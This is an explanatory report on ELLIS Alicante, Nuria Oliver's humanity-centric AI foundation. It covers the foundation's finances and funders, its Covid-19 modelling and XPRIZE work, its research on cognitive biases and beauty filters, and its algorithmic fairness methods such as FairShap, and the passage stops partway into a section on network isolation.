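# ELLIS Alicante: Nuria Oliver's foundation for humanity-centric AI research

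## The foundation, its money and its researchers, 2018 to 2026

ELLIS Alicante is a private, non-profit research foundation in Alicante, Spain. Its research on artificial intelligence (AI) focuses on the people who live with it. It studies how software can model human behaviour, how people and AI systems interact, and what happens when those systems discriminate, mislead or invade privacy. The foundation calls this approach humanity-centric AI and also goes by the name "Institute for Humanity-centric AI". The computer scientist Nuria Oliver is its director. It is tiny by the standards of AI research, with nine employees at the end of 2025 and spending of about €738,000 that year. Its work includes data analysis in the Covid-19 pandemic and research on beauty filters and unfairness in machine-learning models (programs that learn patterns from data). Oliver was also a co-chair in drafting the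 European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

### ELLIS and the choice of Alicante

The foundation takes its name from ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network that tries to keep leading AI researchers in Europe. ELLIS started in April 2018, according to *ELLIS continues to grow* by Cyber Valley, a German research cluster. The founders thought Europe's strong machine-learning groups worked too far apart. In a position paper of May 2020, ELLIS (2020) described "separate islands of excellence" and a lack of critical mass. It proposed research programmes with appointed fellows, a competitive Europe-wide PhD programme, and a network of local sites called units and institutes. ELLIS pointed to Canada, where the research organisation CIFAR had built a network of machine-learning fellows, each with CAN$30,000 a year to spend freely, before the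 country launched its national AI strategy.

To become a unit, a site answers a call for proposals, and an international committee evaluates the bid. ELLIS (2019) announced the first results on 10 December 2019 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in Vancouver. The committee considered 17 sites "ready to be launched", among them Amsterdam, Oxford, Zürich and Alicante. ELLIS planned to open them in April 2020 but held the inauguration that September, with 30 units, according to *Thirteen new units to ELLIS network* by HIIT, a Finnish information-technology institute.

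*The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems ELLIS establishes 17 ELLIS units* (Max-Planck-Institut für Intelligente Systeme, 2019) put the funding behind the launch at more than €200 million across Europe over five years. Alicante seems to have received little of this money from ELLIS itself, which does not appear in the foundation's breakdowns of grants and donations for 2023 to 2025. A unit gets the ELLIS name, the contacts and a share in the PhD programme, but has to find its own budget.

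Unlike most ELLIS units, Alicante had no host university or institute already paying salaries and rent, and the committee chose it before it legally existed. The foundation was established on 25 May 2020 with an endowment of €42,000, according to its first annual report, *Memoria PYME ESFL del Ejercicio Anual terminado el 31 de diciembre de 2020*. ELLIS (2025), a profile of the unit, gives the date as June 2020. The May date is more reliable because the foundation repeats it in every later set of accounts.

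Oliver grew up in Alicante, took a PhD in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then had a long research career in industry, at Microsoft Research, Telefónica and Vodafone. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Oliver describes years of building technology that could understand people, as a first step to helping them, and a growing concern that its effects are not always good. This concern was "the main motivator for my latest career change", from industry to the new foundation. Oliver had also co-founded ELLIS, the network that picked Alicante, and had been vice-president of its board from the beginning.

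### Three research areas and a theory of how they help

The first annual report set out two lines of work. One was the computational modelling of human behaviour. The other was the limits of AI in decisions that weigh heavily on people's lives, such as those in criminal justice, medicine and employment. By 2022 the foundation had three programmes, and ELLIS now describes them as follows:

- "AI that understands us" models the behaviour of individuals and of large groups, with a preference for uses that serve a social purpose. A doctoral project on cognitive biases, the systematic errors in human judgement, belongs here.
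- "AI that interacts with us" covers interactive systems and the study of how people use them. One student is building a chatbot that teaches by asking questions, in the manner of Socrates.
- "AI that we trust" deals with discrimination, loss of privacy, opacity, falsehood and subliminal manipulation. Projects include fairness, explanations that people can follow, and federated learning, a way to train a shared model while the personal data stay where they are.

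The foundation's statutes say it should improve society through research papers, the training of researchers, public talks and events, and expert advice to public and private bodies. They also allow start-ups and patents. The unit counted 20 scientific publications, 68 invited talks and appearances in more than 90 media publications for 2024. Every year it runs an event on AI for hundreds of secondary-school pupils and teachers.

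These are counts of activity, and the foundation itself reports little beyond them. Its accounts include an entry for the number of people who benefit from the research. *Balances de PYMES ESFL a 31 de diciembre de 2022 y 2021* gives this number as "indeterminate", and it was still so in 2025. The foundation aims to publish 70% of its papers in the top quarter of journals and conferences. The accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2025 all state in the same words that it met this target, but they don't list the papers. The ELLIS profile also presents as an achievement that the unit is Google's first result for "bias in beauty filters", but that phrase is so close to the foundation's own research topic that ranking first is little evidence of influence.

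### Six years of accounts

The foundation publishes its accounts every year. Net assets in the table are what it owns minus what it owes.

| Year | Spending (€) | Surplus or deficit (€) | Net assets at year end (€) | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (from 25 May) | 182,583 | +40,123 | 82,123 | 0 |
| 2021 | 343,528 | −27,176 | 54,947 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 565,556 | −60,002 | −11,915 | 7.1 |
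| 2023 | 672,029 | −88,031 | −95,563 | 7.6 |
| 2024 | 761,216 | +60,448 | −34,006 | 10.2 |
| 2025 | 738,276 | +56,313 | 35,776 | 8.9 |

The foundation had no employees in 2020. Its money came from a Covid-19 grant from the Generalitat Valenciana, the regional government, and smaller awards from the BBVA Foundation and a joint Covid fund of Banco Santander, Spain's research council and Spanish universities. It began hiring staff and making losses in 2021.

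Grant repayments explain the foundation's losses in 2022 and 2023 better than a growing payroll does. The Generalitat demanded back part of its earlier grants, and the foundation booked repayments of €58,643 in 2022 and €141,312 in 2023, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Balance de PYMESFL comparativo a 31 de diciembre de 2023 y 2022*. Without them, the foundation would have lost about €1,400 in 2022 and had a surplus of about €53,000 in 2023, so its running costs were roughly in line with its income. The repayments arose from expenses that the foundation had charged to a grant and the Generalitat then refused to cover.

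There were no repayments of this kind in 2024 or 2025, and two surpluses in a row brought net assets back above zero. But excluding equipment grants, the foundation's own funds were only €17,639 at the end of 2025, less than half its initial endowment. Costs have also risen for reasons largely unrelated to research. The foundation's office is now in the Distrito Digital, a technology district in the port of Alicante, and spending on rents and fees rose from about €16,000 in 2023 to about €115,000 in 2024.

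The foundation's early plans were much larger than what it achieved. It planned to have 21 employees in 2022 but had 8, and it budgeted €1.68 million for 2023 but used €676,000. Its 2025 budget was more accurate, with €821,000 planned and €754,000 used.

### The yearly grant from the Generalitat

The Generalitat has been the largest funder throughout. It pays by named grant (*subvención nominativa*), which the regional budget assigns to a named recipient without competition. A government department then signs an agreement or issues a resolution, the foundation submits proof of what it spent during the year, and the department pays. If the department has paid in advance, it can reclaim with interest any money the foundation did not spend or did not justify to the department's satisfaction.

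| Grant for | Award (€) | Date of agreement or award | Amount finally used (€, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 120,000 | 4 December 2020 | 61,000 |
| 2021 | 1,500,000 | 1 September 2021 | 96,000 |
| 2022 | 1,500,000 | 21 November 2022 | 353,000 |
| 2023 | 1,500,000 | 9 December 2023 | 367,000 |
| 2024 | 500,000 | 4 December 2024 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 380,000 | 19 November 2025 | 380,000 |

The figures for 2020 to 2022 in the last column exclude the sums that the foundation gave up, returned or had to repay. The foundation gave up half of the €1.5 million grant for 2021 at the outset, returned €517,283 in May 2023 because it had not spent it, and repaid another €136,750 plus interest in September 2023 after the Generalitat demanded it. The accounts are inconsistent about two of the awards. For 2023, the list of agreements has €460,000 and the notes have €1.5 million. For 2024, the list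 has €460,000 and the notes have €500,000. The amounts used do not depend on which figure is right.

Since 2022 the foundation has spent ten or eleven months of every year without a signed commitment from its main funder. In 2023 it dropped some planned activities because it did not know whether it would have the cash. That year's grant brought in no new money because the Generalitat offset the advance against what the foundation still owed from 2022. ELLIS Alicante's *Cuentas Anuales de PYMES-ESFL del ejercicio 2024* shows that the foundation ended 2024 with €10,244 in cash and €169,602 drawn on a bank credit line. The 2024 grant of €400,000 arrived two months later.

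Much the same happened in 2025. ELLIS Alicante reports in its latest accounts, *Balance de PYMESFL a 31 de diciembre de 2025 y 2024*, that the 2025 award was €40,000 below its estimate and that this limited some of the year's work. The whole €380,000 was still unpaid on 31 December. The foundation received €152,000 of it on 15 May 2026.

The foundation's regional funding survived the change of government in 2023. A reorganised department signed that year's agreement in December, and the amount the foundation could use was slightly higher in each of the next three years than it had been in 2022. However, the funding ceiling fell from €1.5 million to €380,000, which removed room to grow that the foundation had never managed to use. The accounts of June 2026 list no new award since year end, but this doesn't indicate a cut, because the last four awards all came in November or December. The subsidy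 plan that contains the foundation's budget lines covers only 2024 to 2026, so the department will need a new plan for later years.

### Other funders, the trustees and independence

In 2025 grants and donations came to €747,653. The Generalitat gave €370,330, just under half. The American chip maker Intel gave €141,471 through two research gifts, the Banco Sabadell Foundation €103,628, the EU research project ELIAS €103,018, and private donors the remaining €29,206. The Generalitat's share had been 70% in 2023. European money replaced part of that share, but corporate money replaced more of it. Intel and the Banco Sabadell Foundation together provided 16% of grants and donations in 2023 and 33% in 2025.

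European funding should grow again. ELIAS provides the foundation with €329,000 for 2023 to 2027, of which only about €36,000 was left to spend at the end of 2025. A second EU project, ELLIOT, provides €596,250 for 2025 to 2029, close to €150,000 a year if spread evenly, and the foundation had used none of it by the end of 2025. ELLIOT is the foundation's largest secure sum, and unlike the regional grant it does not need renewing every autumn. But the money is for work on that project, so it cannot simply replace a late grant that covers general running costs.

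Five trustees govern the foundation. Christof Beaupoil chairs the board, and the others are Bernhard Schölkopf, Elías Fereres Castiel, Sara Gómez Martín and María Victoria Carrascosa Chaques. Schölkopf sits on the board as president of ELLIS, and is the only trustee whose outside office the accounts mention. Because he is a trustee and Oliver is on the board of ELLIS, the network is not much of an outside check on the foundation.

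This funding base could limit researchers' freedom to say what they find, which is a greater concern for a group that advises governments. The foundation's net assets were negative in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in each year's accounts the management and trustees justified treating it as a going concern partly by counting on the Generalitat for whatever support proved necessary. This dependence seems to threaten the foundation's survival more than its findings, since most of its research does not judge the regional government. The exception is the pandemic work, some of which the Generalitat paid for. The foundation has also been willing to challenge its main funder. After the Generalitat reclaimed €58,643 of the 2020 grant and rejected an appeal, the foundation took the case to the region's high court, where it was awaiting judgment in mid-2024. Neither of the two later sets of accounts includes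 a refund.

Corporate gifts are more closely tied to research topics. The agreements with Intel are labelled "Unrestricted Open IP Research Gift", which suggests that Intel neither requires particular results nor claims exclusive rights to them. But one agreement is for work on responsible human-AI systems, and the other is for work on "fair, safe and truthful" large language models (the technology behind chatbots). A company can influence which questions get funded without dictating the conclusions. The Banco Sabadell Foundation's €80,000 a year goes to doctoral scholarships, and the bank has a separate memorandum with ELLIS Alicante on cooperation in AI.

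The foundation has ordinary safeguards. The trustees are unpaid, and the only fee connected with the board is €2,420 a year for its secretary, who is not a trustee. The foundation was not required to have its 2020 accounts audited, but it has paid for audits since. It publishes the accounts on its website, with funders named and amounts listed, so readers can check who paid for what, which many research groups don't allow. The accounts contain no sign that anyone chose a softer topic with a donor in mind, though they cannot rule it out.

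### Doctoral students and postdocs

The foundation trains researchers mainly through the ELLIS PhD and postdoc programme. Each participant has supervisors at a main host and a second host, and spends part of the time at the second. This arrangement responds to the complaint that research groups are isolated, because someone who has worked at both hosts connects them.

Alicante both hosts researchers from other institutions and sends its own to them. Kajetan Schweighofer, a doctoral student at the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, came to Alicante, his second site, to work on uncertainty and fairness. Erik Derner, a postdoc at Alicante who studies language models, had the Czech Technical University in Prague as his second site. In 2024 the foundation also signed visiting-researcher agreements for two of its doctoral students, Adrián Arnaiz-Rodríguez with the Max Planck Institute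 for Software Systems and Aditya Gulati with the Fondazione Bruno Kessler.

By May 2025, ELLIS counted one postdoc and nine doctoral students whom Alicante had hosted or was about to host as their first or second site. It also described a team of ten researchers under Oliver, with 16 associates at other institutions. The foundation itself employed slightly fewer researchers. Its ten employees at the end of 2024 were six doctoral students, one postdoc, the director, the operations director and the office manager. Visitors and students employed by other universities probably account for the difference. A year later, there were four doctoral students and two postdocs.

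Nine doctoral students in five years is a lot for a group this size, and they do much of the research. Six of the ten projects that ELLIS lists are theses by students at Alicante. ELLIS does not report where the students went after they finished. Since the network exists to keep such researchers in Europe, their next jobs would be a better measure of the programme than the number who enrolled.

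## Modelling human behaviour: the pandemic, cognitive biases and beauty filters

The foundation's research on human behaviour grew out of Covid-19. In March 2020, two months before the foundation legally existed, Oliver offered the Valencian government help with data. She became the regional president's commissioner for AI and led a group of around two dozen scientists, most of whom worked at the region's universities. *How Valencia crushed Covid with AI* (Marx, 2021) describes the group as a volunteer team. The group advised the presidency until April 2022.

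### Phone data, epidemic models and a survey

Spain's statistics institute gave the group anonymised counts of people moving between areas, from the country's three largest mobile operators. Oliver (2022), in *Data Science for Social Good*, reports that from 16 March to 27 April 2020, 88% of the region's people stayed in their home area on working days and 92% did at weekends and on holidays. Oliver takes this as evidence of high compliance with the stay-at-home campaign. But the data only show whether people left their area, so someone who visited neighbours every day would still count as having stayed.

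The group also looked for "mobility communities", sets of places with a lot of movement inside them and little across their borders. It found 27 in a reference week of November 2019 and between 50 and 60 during the first lockdown. Sealing off such an area in a local lockdown achieves little, because few people cross its border anyway. Some communities crossed regional boundaries, and Oliver concluded that neighbouring regions should coordinate their restrictions.

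One epidemic model divided the population into susceptible, exposed, infected and removed people and calculated the flows between these groups. Its results suggested that official counts included only about 10% of infections at the start of the pandemic and almost all of them by July 2020. Another model simulated each of the region's roughly five million inhabitants, and in these simulations contact tracing that was 40% effective reduced cases considerably. Other models forecast hospital admissions and intensive-care occupancy in each of the 24 health departments a few days ahead, and the departments used the intensive-care forecasts in their daily planning. Oliver illustrates the accuracy of these models with graphs rather than error rates, which makes them hard to compare with simpler methods.

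The survey, COVID19Impact, went online on the evening of 28 March 2020 and spread through Twitter and WhatsApp. It received more than 140,000 answers within two days. *Assessing the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic in Spain* (Oliver, Barber and colleagues, 2020) analysed 141,865 answers from the first six days. It found that 28% of participants lacked what they needed to isolate themselves properly. Only 1% had been tested, while 6% could not get a test that a doctor had recommended. Official statistics had little on such questions, and the regional government used the answers regularly.

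The sample was very large, but people chose whether to take part. About 72% of respondents lived in the Valencian region and 60% were women. The researchers reweighted the answers to match Spain's population by age, gender, place and profession, and reported a margin of error below one percentage point. That margin covers only chance variation, not the possibility that people who answer a Covid survey worry more about Covid than others of the same age and job.

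Oliver and colleagues used the answers to estimate that 5% of Spain's population had been infected, while a team at Imperial College London had estimated 15%. A later antibody study by the health ministry provided a good outside check, also finding about 5%. The ethical approval was a weaker check because it came from the president's cabinet, part of the government that would use the results.

The survey stayed online and collected over 700,000 answers from 11 countries, according to *Social isolation during the COVID-19 pandemic in Spain*. This later study estimated that almost 26% of people in Spain were socially isolated in the second half of 2021.

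### The XPRIZE contest

In November 2020 XPRIZE, an organisation that runs prize competitions, launched the $500,000 Pandemic Response Challenge with the technology company Cognizant. Teams first had to predict Covid-19 cases around the world. The best teams then built "prescriptors", programs that recommend restrictions. Over 100 teams joined and 48 reached the final, according to XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge*. Cognizant (2021) announced two winners on 9 March 2021: ValenciaIA4COVID, which Oliver led with the mathematician J. Alberto Conejero, and the Slovenian team JSI vs COVID. XPRIZE placed the Valencian team first but gave each team $250,000.

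The region's universities did most of the Valencia IA4COVID work. *La iniciativa Valencia IA4COVID* (Conejero and Oliver, 2022) lists 14 team members, and Oliver is the only one from ELLIS Alicante. The others came from three universities and FISABIO, a health research foundation.

The predictor had to cover 236 countries and regions for up to 180 days ahead and account for the restrictions in each. Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues explain in *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19* that it forecasts a growth ratio, R, rather than forecasting cases directly. To get R, the model divides the seven-day average of new cases by the same average a day earlier, then divides the result by the share of the population still susceptible. The second division separates the spread of the virus from the slowdown that occurs as fewer people remain to be infected.

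Two neural networks work on the last 21 days of data. One produces a number h from past values of R. The other produces a number g from eight kinds of restriction, such as school and workplace closures. The model combines them like this:

predicted R = (1 − g) × h

Stricter rules raise g, which lowers the forecast. Suppose h is 1.10, which means infections would grow by about 10% a day early in an epidemic, and the restrictions give a g of 0.2. The predicted R is then 0.88, and infections shrink. The model converts R back into a number of cases, then forecasts the next day. Because epidemics took different courses, the team trained eight versions of the first network for groups of countries with similar case histories, and a general version that worked well for 135 countries and regions.

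Over three weeks, the predictor's average error was 126 cases per 100,000 inhabitants, 20% lower than the organisers' model. Over 180 days, it was 804 cases, or 14% lower. These results put the team third among all entrants by average rank, so prediction alone can't explain its first place.

### How the prescriptor chose restrictions

The prescriptor looked for plans with few infections and low "stringency", the contest's measure of what restrictions cost. It worked in five steps:

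1. The team described each day's restrictions with 12 numbers, one per measure. School closure, for instance, runs from 0 (none) to 3. This gives 7,776,000 possible combinations. The stringency of a plan is the sum of these levels over all days, with each level multiplied by the cost of that measure.
2. The team ran a sample of combinations through the organisers' standard predictor. A combination that stayed in place for about three weeks led to the same R in every country, so the team could score it once and reuse the score everywhere. It did this for 54,652 combinations.
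3. For a given set of costs, the program picks out the combinations that no other combination beats on both stringency and cases. It adds some from a simpler method, which ranks measures by their influence on R relative to their cost and switches them on in that order. Workplace closures had the most influence, followed by school closures.
4. It arranges the combinations into schedules and keeps each one in force for at least 14 days. In one 60-day example, 19 combinations made 6,859 possible schedules, and only 225 of them were unbeaten.
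5. It keeps up to ten schedules that range from lenient to strict and change the rules as rarely as possible.

Valencia IA4COVID's *Qualitative Phase 2 Document* compares two of the ten plans for Israel in a table, which also includes an invented third plan to show how the program discards options.

| Plan | Stringency | Predicted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 157.5 | 447,345 |
| Strict | 798.7 | 342,122 |
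| Invented | 850 | 400,000 |

The program would drop the invented plan, because the strict plan is less stringent and has fewer cases. It could not rank the other two, because the strict plan avoids about 105,000 infections, or 24%, but is five times as stringent. Choosing between them depends on how much harm an infection does compared with a closed school. The computer scientist Francisco Escolano, a member of the team, told Marx that politicians have to set the acceptable costs.

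### What the contest could not test, and what the government used

*Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) explains that a region can't follow dozens of teams' plans at once, so the organisers fed each plan into a predictor and counted the cases it forecast. Nobody tested the plans on a real population, so a plan could score well by exploiting the predictor's errors.

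This is a particular problem for the Valencian prescriptor because the finding in step 2, which the team called the "Rn synchronization principle", came from experiments on the standard predictor, not from real epidemics. The same rules can work differently in two countries because people in one comply less, live in more crowded homes or face a new variant. The principle may mostly describe how the organisers built the predictor. Lozano and colleagues left a theoretical proof and the effect of vaccination to future work.

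The costs were also artificial. The team tested its prescriptor with equal costs for all measures and with random ones. In July 2022, more than a year after the contest, Conejero and Oliver were still working on more exact costs for each level of restriction.

Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant's AI laboratory later trained neural networks to imitate all 169 prescriptors from the contest, then recombined the networks. Measured with the same predictor, the new programs improved on about 75% of the imitations' best trade-offs.

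The Valencian government used the forecasts. The team supplied daily predictions from the end of December 2020, just as the third wave was starting. According to Marx, the model forecast the day in late January when infections began to fall and came within a percentage point of the total number of cases. This helped hospitals prepare. Ana Berenguer, an official in the president's cabinet who worked closely with Oliver, told Marx that a judge approved a curfew and restaurant closures in December after seeing the group's data. This is the clearest example of the work affecting a decision, though the account comes from a partner in the project.

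But the title of Marx's article, *How Valencia crushed Covid with AI*, is overstated. By Marx's own figures, the region recorded an average of 1,450 infections a day in late December and over 8,000 by late January, while daily deaths rose sixfold. In Europe, only a few areas of Portugal had a higher 14-day infection rate. An accurate forecast can help hospitals find beds in time without preventing the wave, and no one has estimated how many infections or deaths the forecasts prevented.

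There is no comparable evidence that any government followed the prescriptor. During the contest, the team wrote that the Valencian government planned to use it in the following months. IRCAI (2022), an AI research centre under the auspices of UNESCO, listed the tool as "early stage" and described a dashboard that the researchers were still building.

### Why software should allow for cognitive biases

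After the pandemic models, which dealt with the behaviour of large groups, the foundation's next project on behaviour was Aditya Gulati's doctoral work on how individuals make judgements. *BIASeD* (2022) proposes a classification of cognitive biases for designers of AI systems and selects 20 that such systems could take into account. Companies have long used these biases to manipulate customers, but *BIASeD* recommends using knowledge of them to help people and machines work together.

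The reasoning is that a system that treats people as rational will misinterpret their behaviour. If a program learns to rank job applicants from the past choices of a recruiter who favoured attractive people, it will favour them too unless its designers have allowed for this. The way a system presents its advice can also create a bias. Someone who sees the system's answer before thinking about the question may stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

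Other research supports the concern. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI suggestions, cites experiments in which anchoring grew stronger when people had little time to decide. It also cites evidence that contact with a biased algorithm can amplify people's biases more than contact with other people does. These results don't show that software with a model of human bias would lead to better decisions, and *BIASeD* sets out directions for research rather than a working system.

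### Putting filters on 100,000 faces

Gulati's later work focused on the attractiveness halo effect, the tendency to assume that attractive people have unrelated good qualities, such as intelligence or honesty. Researchers testing this bias need faces that differ only in attractiveness. Beauty filters can produce them, and Piera Riccio was already studying these filters at the foundation.

The filters on Instagram and similar platforms are hard to study because most work only on live video from a phone's camera. *OpenFilter* (Riccio, Psomas and colleagues, 2022) applied them to stored photographs. It ran Instagram on a computer that imitated an Android phone, with a virtual webcam that showed the photographs in place of a live face. An automatic clicker applied the filter and saved the result. The system processed a picture every four seconds, or about 22,000 a day.

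Riccio and colleagues applied eight popular beauty filters to FairFace, a public collection of 108,501 faces chosen for their diversity, and published the result as FairBeauty. To test whether the filters make faces more alike, they used each of six face-recognition models to compare 500 pairs of faces before and after filtering. These models turn each face into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the faces are. With all six models, the filtered faces were closer together on average, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

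The implications for beauty standards are less clear. For comparison, the team blurred and pixelated the original photographs, which made the faces more alike by a similar amount. Beauty filters smooth the skin, so some of the added similarity may come from lost detail rather than from noses and lips approaching one ideal. Recognition models could also still tell the filtered faces apart. When the team applied a mix of the filters to another collection, the accuracy of three models stayed above 99%, and the strongest single filter only reduced it from 99.8% to about 96%.

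Riccio then looked at race in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (2022), a preliminary paper with Oliver that presented early results as "a call to action" for computer-vision researchers. A larger study in 2024 used 3,164 roughly frontal photographs, balanced by race and gender. The researchers ran race-classification software on the original and filtered versions. ELLIS Alicante's *The Beautyverse* reports that the software got worse at classifying filtered faces of most races but better at classifying white ones. Filters made the software more likely to label a face "white", whatever the person's race. The researchers also examined which features drove the change and concluded that the filters altered facial features as well as lightening the skin.

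This is stronger evidence of a shared ideal than the similarity test, because the errors lean in one direction. However, it comes from a program that sorts faces into seven crude categories, and human viewers might not see the same shift. The photographs are also more varied than typical filter users' selfies, as Riccio and colleagues acknowledge for the whole collection.

None of these experiments measured harm to people who use filters. The user studies that Riccio and colleagues cite are small. One had 33 participants and examined self-esteem and the features people would like to have. Another applied 18 Snapchat filters to 40 people's faces and found that they judged changes to their own faces much as they judged changes to others'. Studies this small and short can't establish that filters cause lasting dissatisfaction among millions of users.

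Some critics make stronger claims than these data support. *Filters of Identity* (2025), a position paper, argues that filters and content moderation together create a hierarchy of looks, because filters set the norm and platforms decide which pictures spread. A researcher interviewed in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Spotlight* (2025) argues that filters create beauty norms as well as reflect them. TikTok has a policy against filters that promote unrealistic beauty standards. The critics' argument is plausible, but testing it would require tracking what people see and how their ideals change, which an analysis of photographs can't do.

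### The halo effect in people and in language models

*What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024) examined the halo effect by applying a popular beauty filter to photographs of 462 people and having 2,748 participants rate faces for attractiveness and other socially desirable qualities. The same person appeared with and without the filter, so a difference in ratings must come from the filter. Many other studies of the halo effect compare attractive people with less attractive ones, who may also differ in expression, clothing or the quality of the photograph. The study also examined how the age, gender and ethnicity of both the faces and the raters affected the judgements.

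The halo effect persisted. The study also discusses whether filters could weaken it. If everyone used one, differences in attractiveness would shrink, and the bias would have less effect. But everyone would then have to adopt the narrow ideal that Riccio's work describes, and anyone who didn't use a filter would look worse by comparison.

The participants rated photographs of strangers and had nothing at stake. A recruiter also reads a CV, holds an interview and may have to justify the choice. Older research links attractiveness to better school grades, promotions and more lenient criminal sentences, so the bias probably matters outside the laboratory, but the filter experiment does not show how much a filtered profile picture would improve someone's chance of getting a job.

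The researchers then repeated the comparison with multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested the models on original and filtered faces in scenarios about jobs, character traits and other conditions. The filter made a statistically significant difference in 83.8% of scenarios on average, ranging from 79.1% for Microsoft's Phi3.5 to 90.1% for DeepSeek. For jobs that people stereotypically associate with good looks, the figure across all models was 91.1%.

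These percentages measure how often attractiveness affected the answers, not how strongly. A small but consistent shift can be statistically significant, and a difference alone does not show whether the answers favoured the attractive face. The tested models are also well over a year old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. Still, a model that judges character from a face is relying on a poor cue, whichever way its answers shift. This would affect hiring only if an employer gave such a model applicants' photographs and acted on its answers, and leaving the photographs out would remove the cue.

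## Measuring and reducing unfairness in machine-learning models, 2021 to 2026

A model can remain biased after a cue is removed from its input. If a lender deletes sex from its records, for example, occupation or working hours may still reveal it. The foundation's research on algorithmic fairness covers how to detect such unequal treatment of social groups and what to change in the data or the decision rule to reduce it.

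### Two measures that can conflict

A protected attribute is a characteristic such as sex, age or race that defines the groups being compared. Demographic parity requires a model to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the model to approve the same share of the people in each group who deserve approval, such as borrowers who would repay.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 would.

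| Bank's rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Share of good payers approved in A | Share of good payers approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay and nobody else | 60 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Approve 45 from each group, good payers first | 45 | 45 | 75% | 100% |

Approving all the good payers and no one else satisfies equal opportunity but misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. Approving 45 applicants from each group achieves demographic parity but misses equal opportunity by 25 points. The bank could satisfy both by approving 60 from each group, good payers first, but 30 of the loans to group B would default.

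A stricter measure, equalised odds, rules out that solution because it also requires equal approval rates among people who would not repay. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) points out that demographic parity and equalised odds are incompatible when groups repay at different rates. The only exception is a model that approves bad payers as often as good ones, which makes it useless. Somebody therefore has to choose between the measures, because the data don't determine which one to use.

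### FairShap: giving training examples different weights

FairShap corrects training data before a model learns from them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. Here the players are the training examples. The value of example i is

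φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where n is the number of examples, S runs through every subset that leaves out i, v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. In words, it is the average change in performance when i joins the others.

Computing this directly would mean training a model on every possible subset. FairShap instead uses a shortcut that is exact for nearest-neighbour models, which classify a person by looking at the most similar training examples. It works like this:

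1. FairShap takes a reference set, either a small, fair collection or a held-out part of the same data. For each person in it, the program sorts the training examples by similarity.
2. It works out how much each example helps to classify that person correctly. Suppose there are three examples and the model looks only at the nearest. If the nearest has the right label, the next the wrong one and the farthest the right one, their values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. These add up to 1 because the model gets this person right.
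3. It averages the values over the people in the reference set who deserve a positive result, separately for each group.
4. For equal opportunity, it subtracts the advantaged group's average from the disadvantaged group's and turns the differences into weights. Examples that mainly help the disadvantaged group then count for more in training. The version for equalised odds also takes wrongful approvals into account.

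Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver tested FairShap on three standard data sets: German Credit (credit risk), Adult (whether someone earns over $50,000) and COMPAS (reoffending). They repeated each test on 50 random splits of the data. The table compares FairShap's equalised-odds version against no weighting and against an older method that gives the same weight to everyone who shares a group and outcome. Gaps are in percentage points. Macro-F1 is a performance score that counts rare and common outcomes equally, and higher is better.

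| Data and attribute | Gap: no weights / group weights / FairShap | Macro-F1: no weights / group weights / FairShap |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 18.5 / 12.3 / 0.2 | 0.519 / 0.514 / 0.477 |
| German Credit, age | 34.5 / 2.9 / 0.3 | 0.524 / 0.396 / 0.353 |
| Adult, sex | 27.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.680 / 0.684 / 0.683 |
| COMPAS, sex | 19.9 / 3.8 / 3.6 | 0.662 / 0.660 / 0.659 |
| COMPAS, race | 21.8 / 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.658 / 0.646 / 0.646 |

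FairShap clearly beats the older method, group weights, only on German Credit, where it also reduces performance the most. On Adult and COMPAS the two are almost equal, and group weights are simpler and, on large data sets, faster to compute. Unlike group weights, FairShap gives each example its own value, which a researcher can inspect or use to decide what to remove. Deleting about 5% of COMPAS or 10% of German Credit on this basis made the models noticeably fairer.

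The near-zero gaps are averages, so they can also hide larger gaps in individual models. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver count a gap as positive or negative depending on which group the model favours, so a model that favours men can cancel out one that favours women. In German Credit, the average gap for sex is 0.2 points, with a spread of 3.1 points either way, so any single model might still have a noticeable gap.

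They also tried FairShap on software that classifies faces as male or female. The training photographs came from a biased collection, and the reference set came from FairFace, the diverse collection that the foundation also used in its beauty-filter research. Weighting the training photographs raised the share of women classified correctly from 63.5% to 78.2% but lowered the share of men from 89.6% to 81.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.9%. A network trained on FairFace reached 90.9% with almost no gap between women and men, so training on good data works better than weighting biased data when there is enough good data.

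### Isolation in social networks

A group can also be at a disadvantage because of its position in a social network, if news of jobs or housing reaches its members late. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Curto and Oliver (2023), in *Structural Group Unfairness*, measure this with effective resistance, a quantity from the theory of electrical circuits. If every friendship is a wire with one unit of resistance, the resistance between persons u and v is

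R(u,v) = (e_u − e_v)ᵀ L⁺ (e_u − e_v)

Here e_u is a list with a 1 in person u's place and 0 everywhere else. L is a table with each person's number of friends on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of friends and 0 for other pairs. L⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse, which L does not have. R(u,v) is low when many short routes connect u and v, and high when information can pass between them only along a few long ones. Unlike the number of steps on the shortest route, it takes the alternative routes into account.

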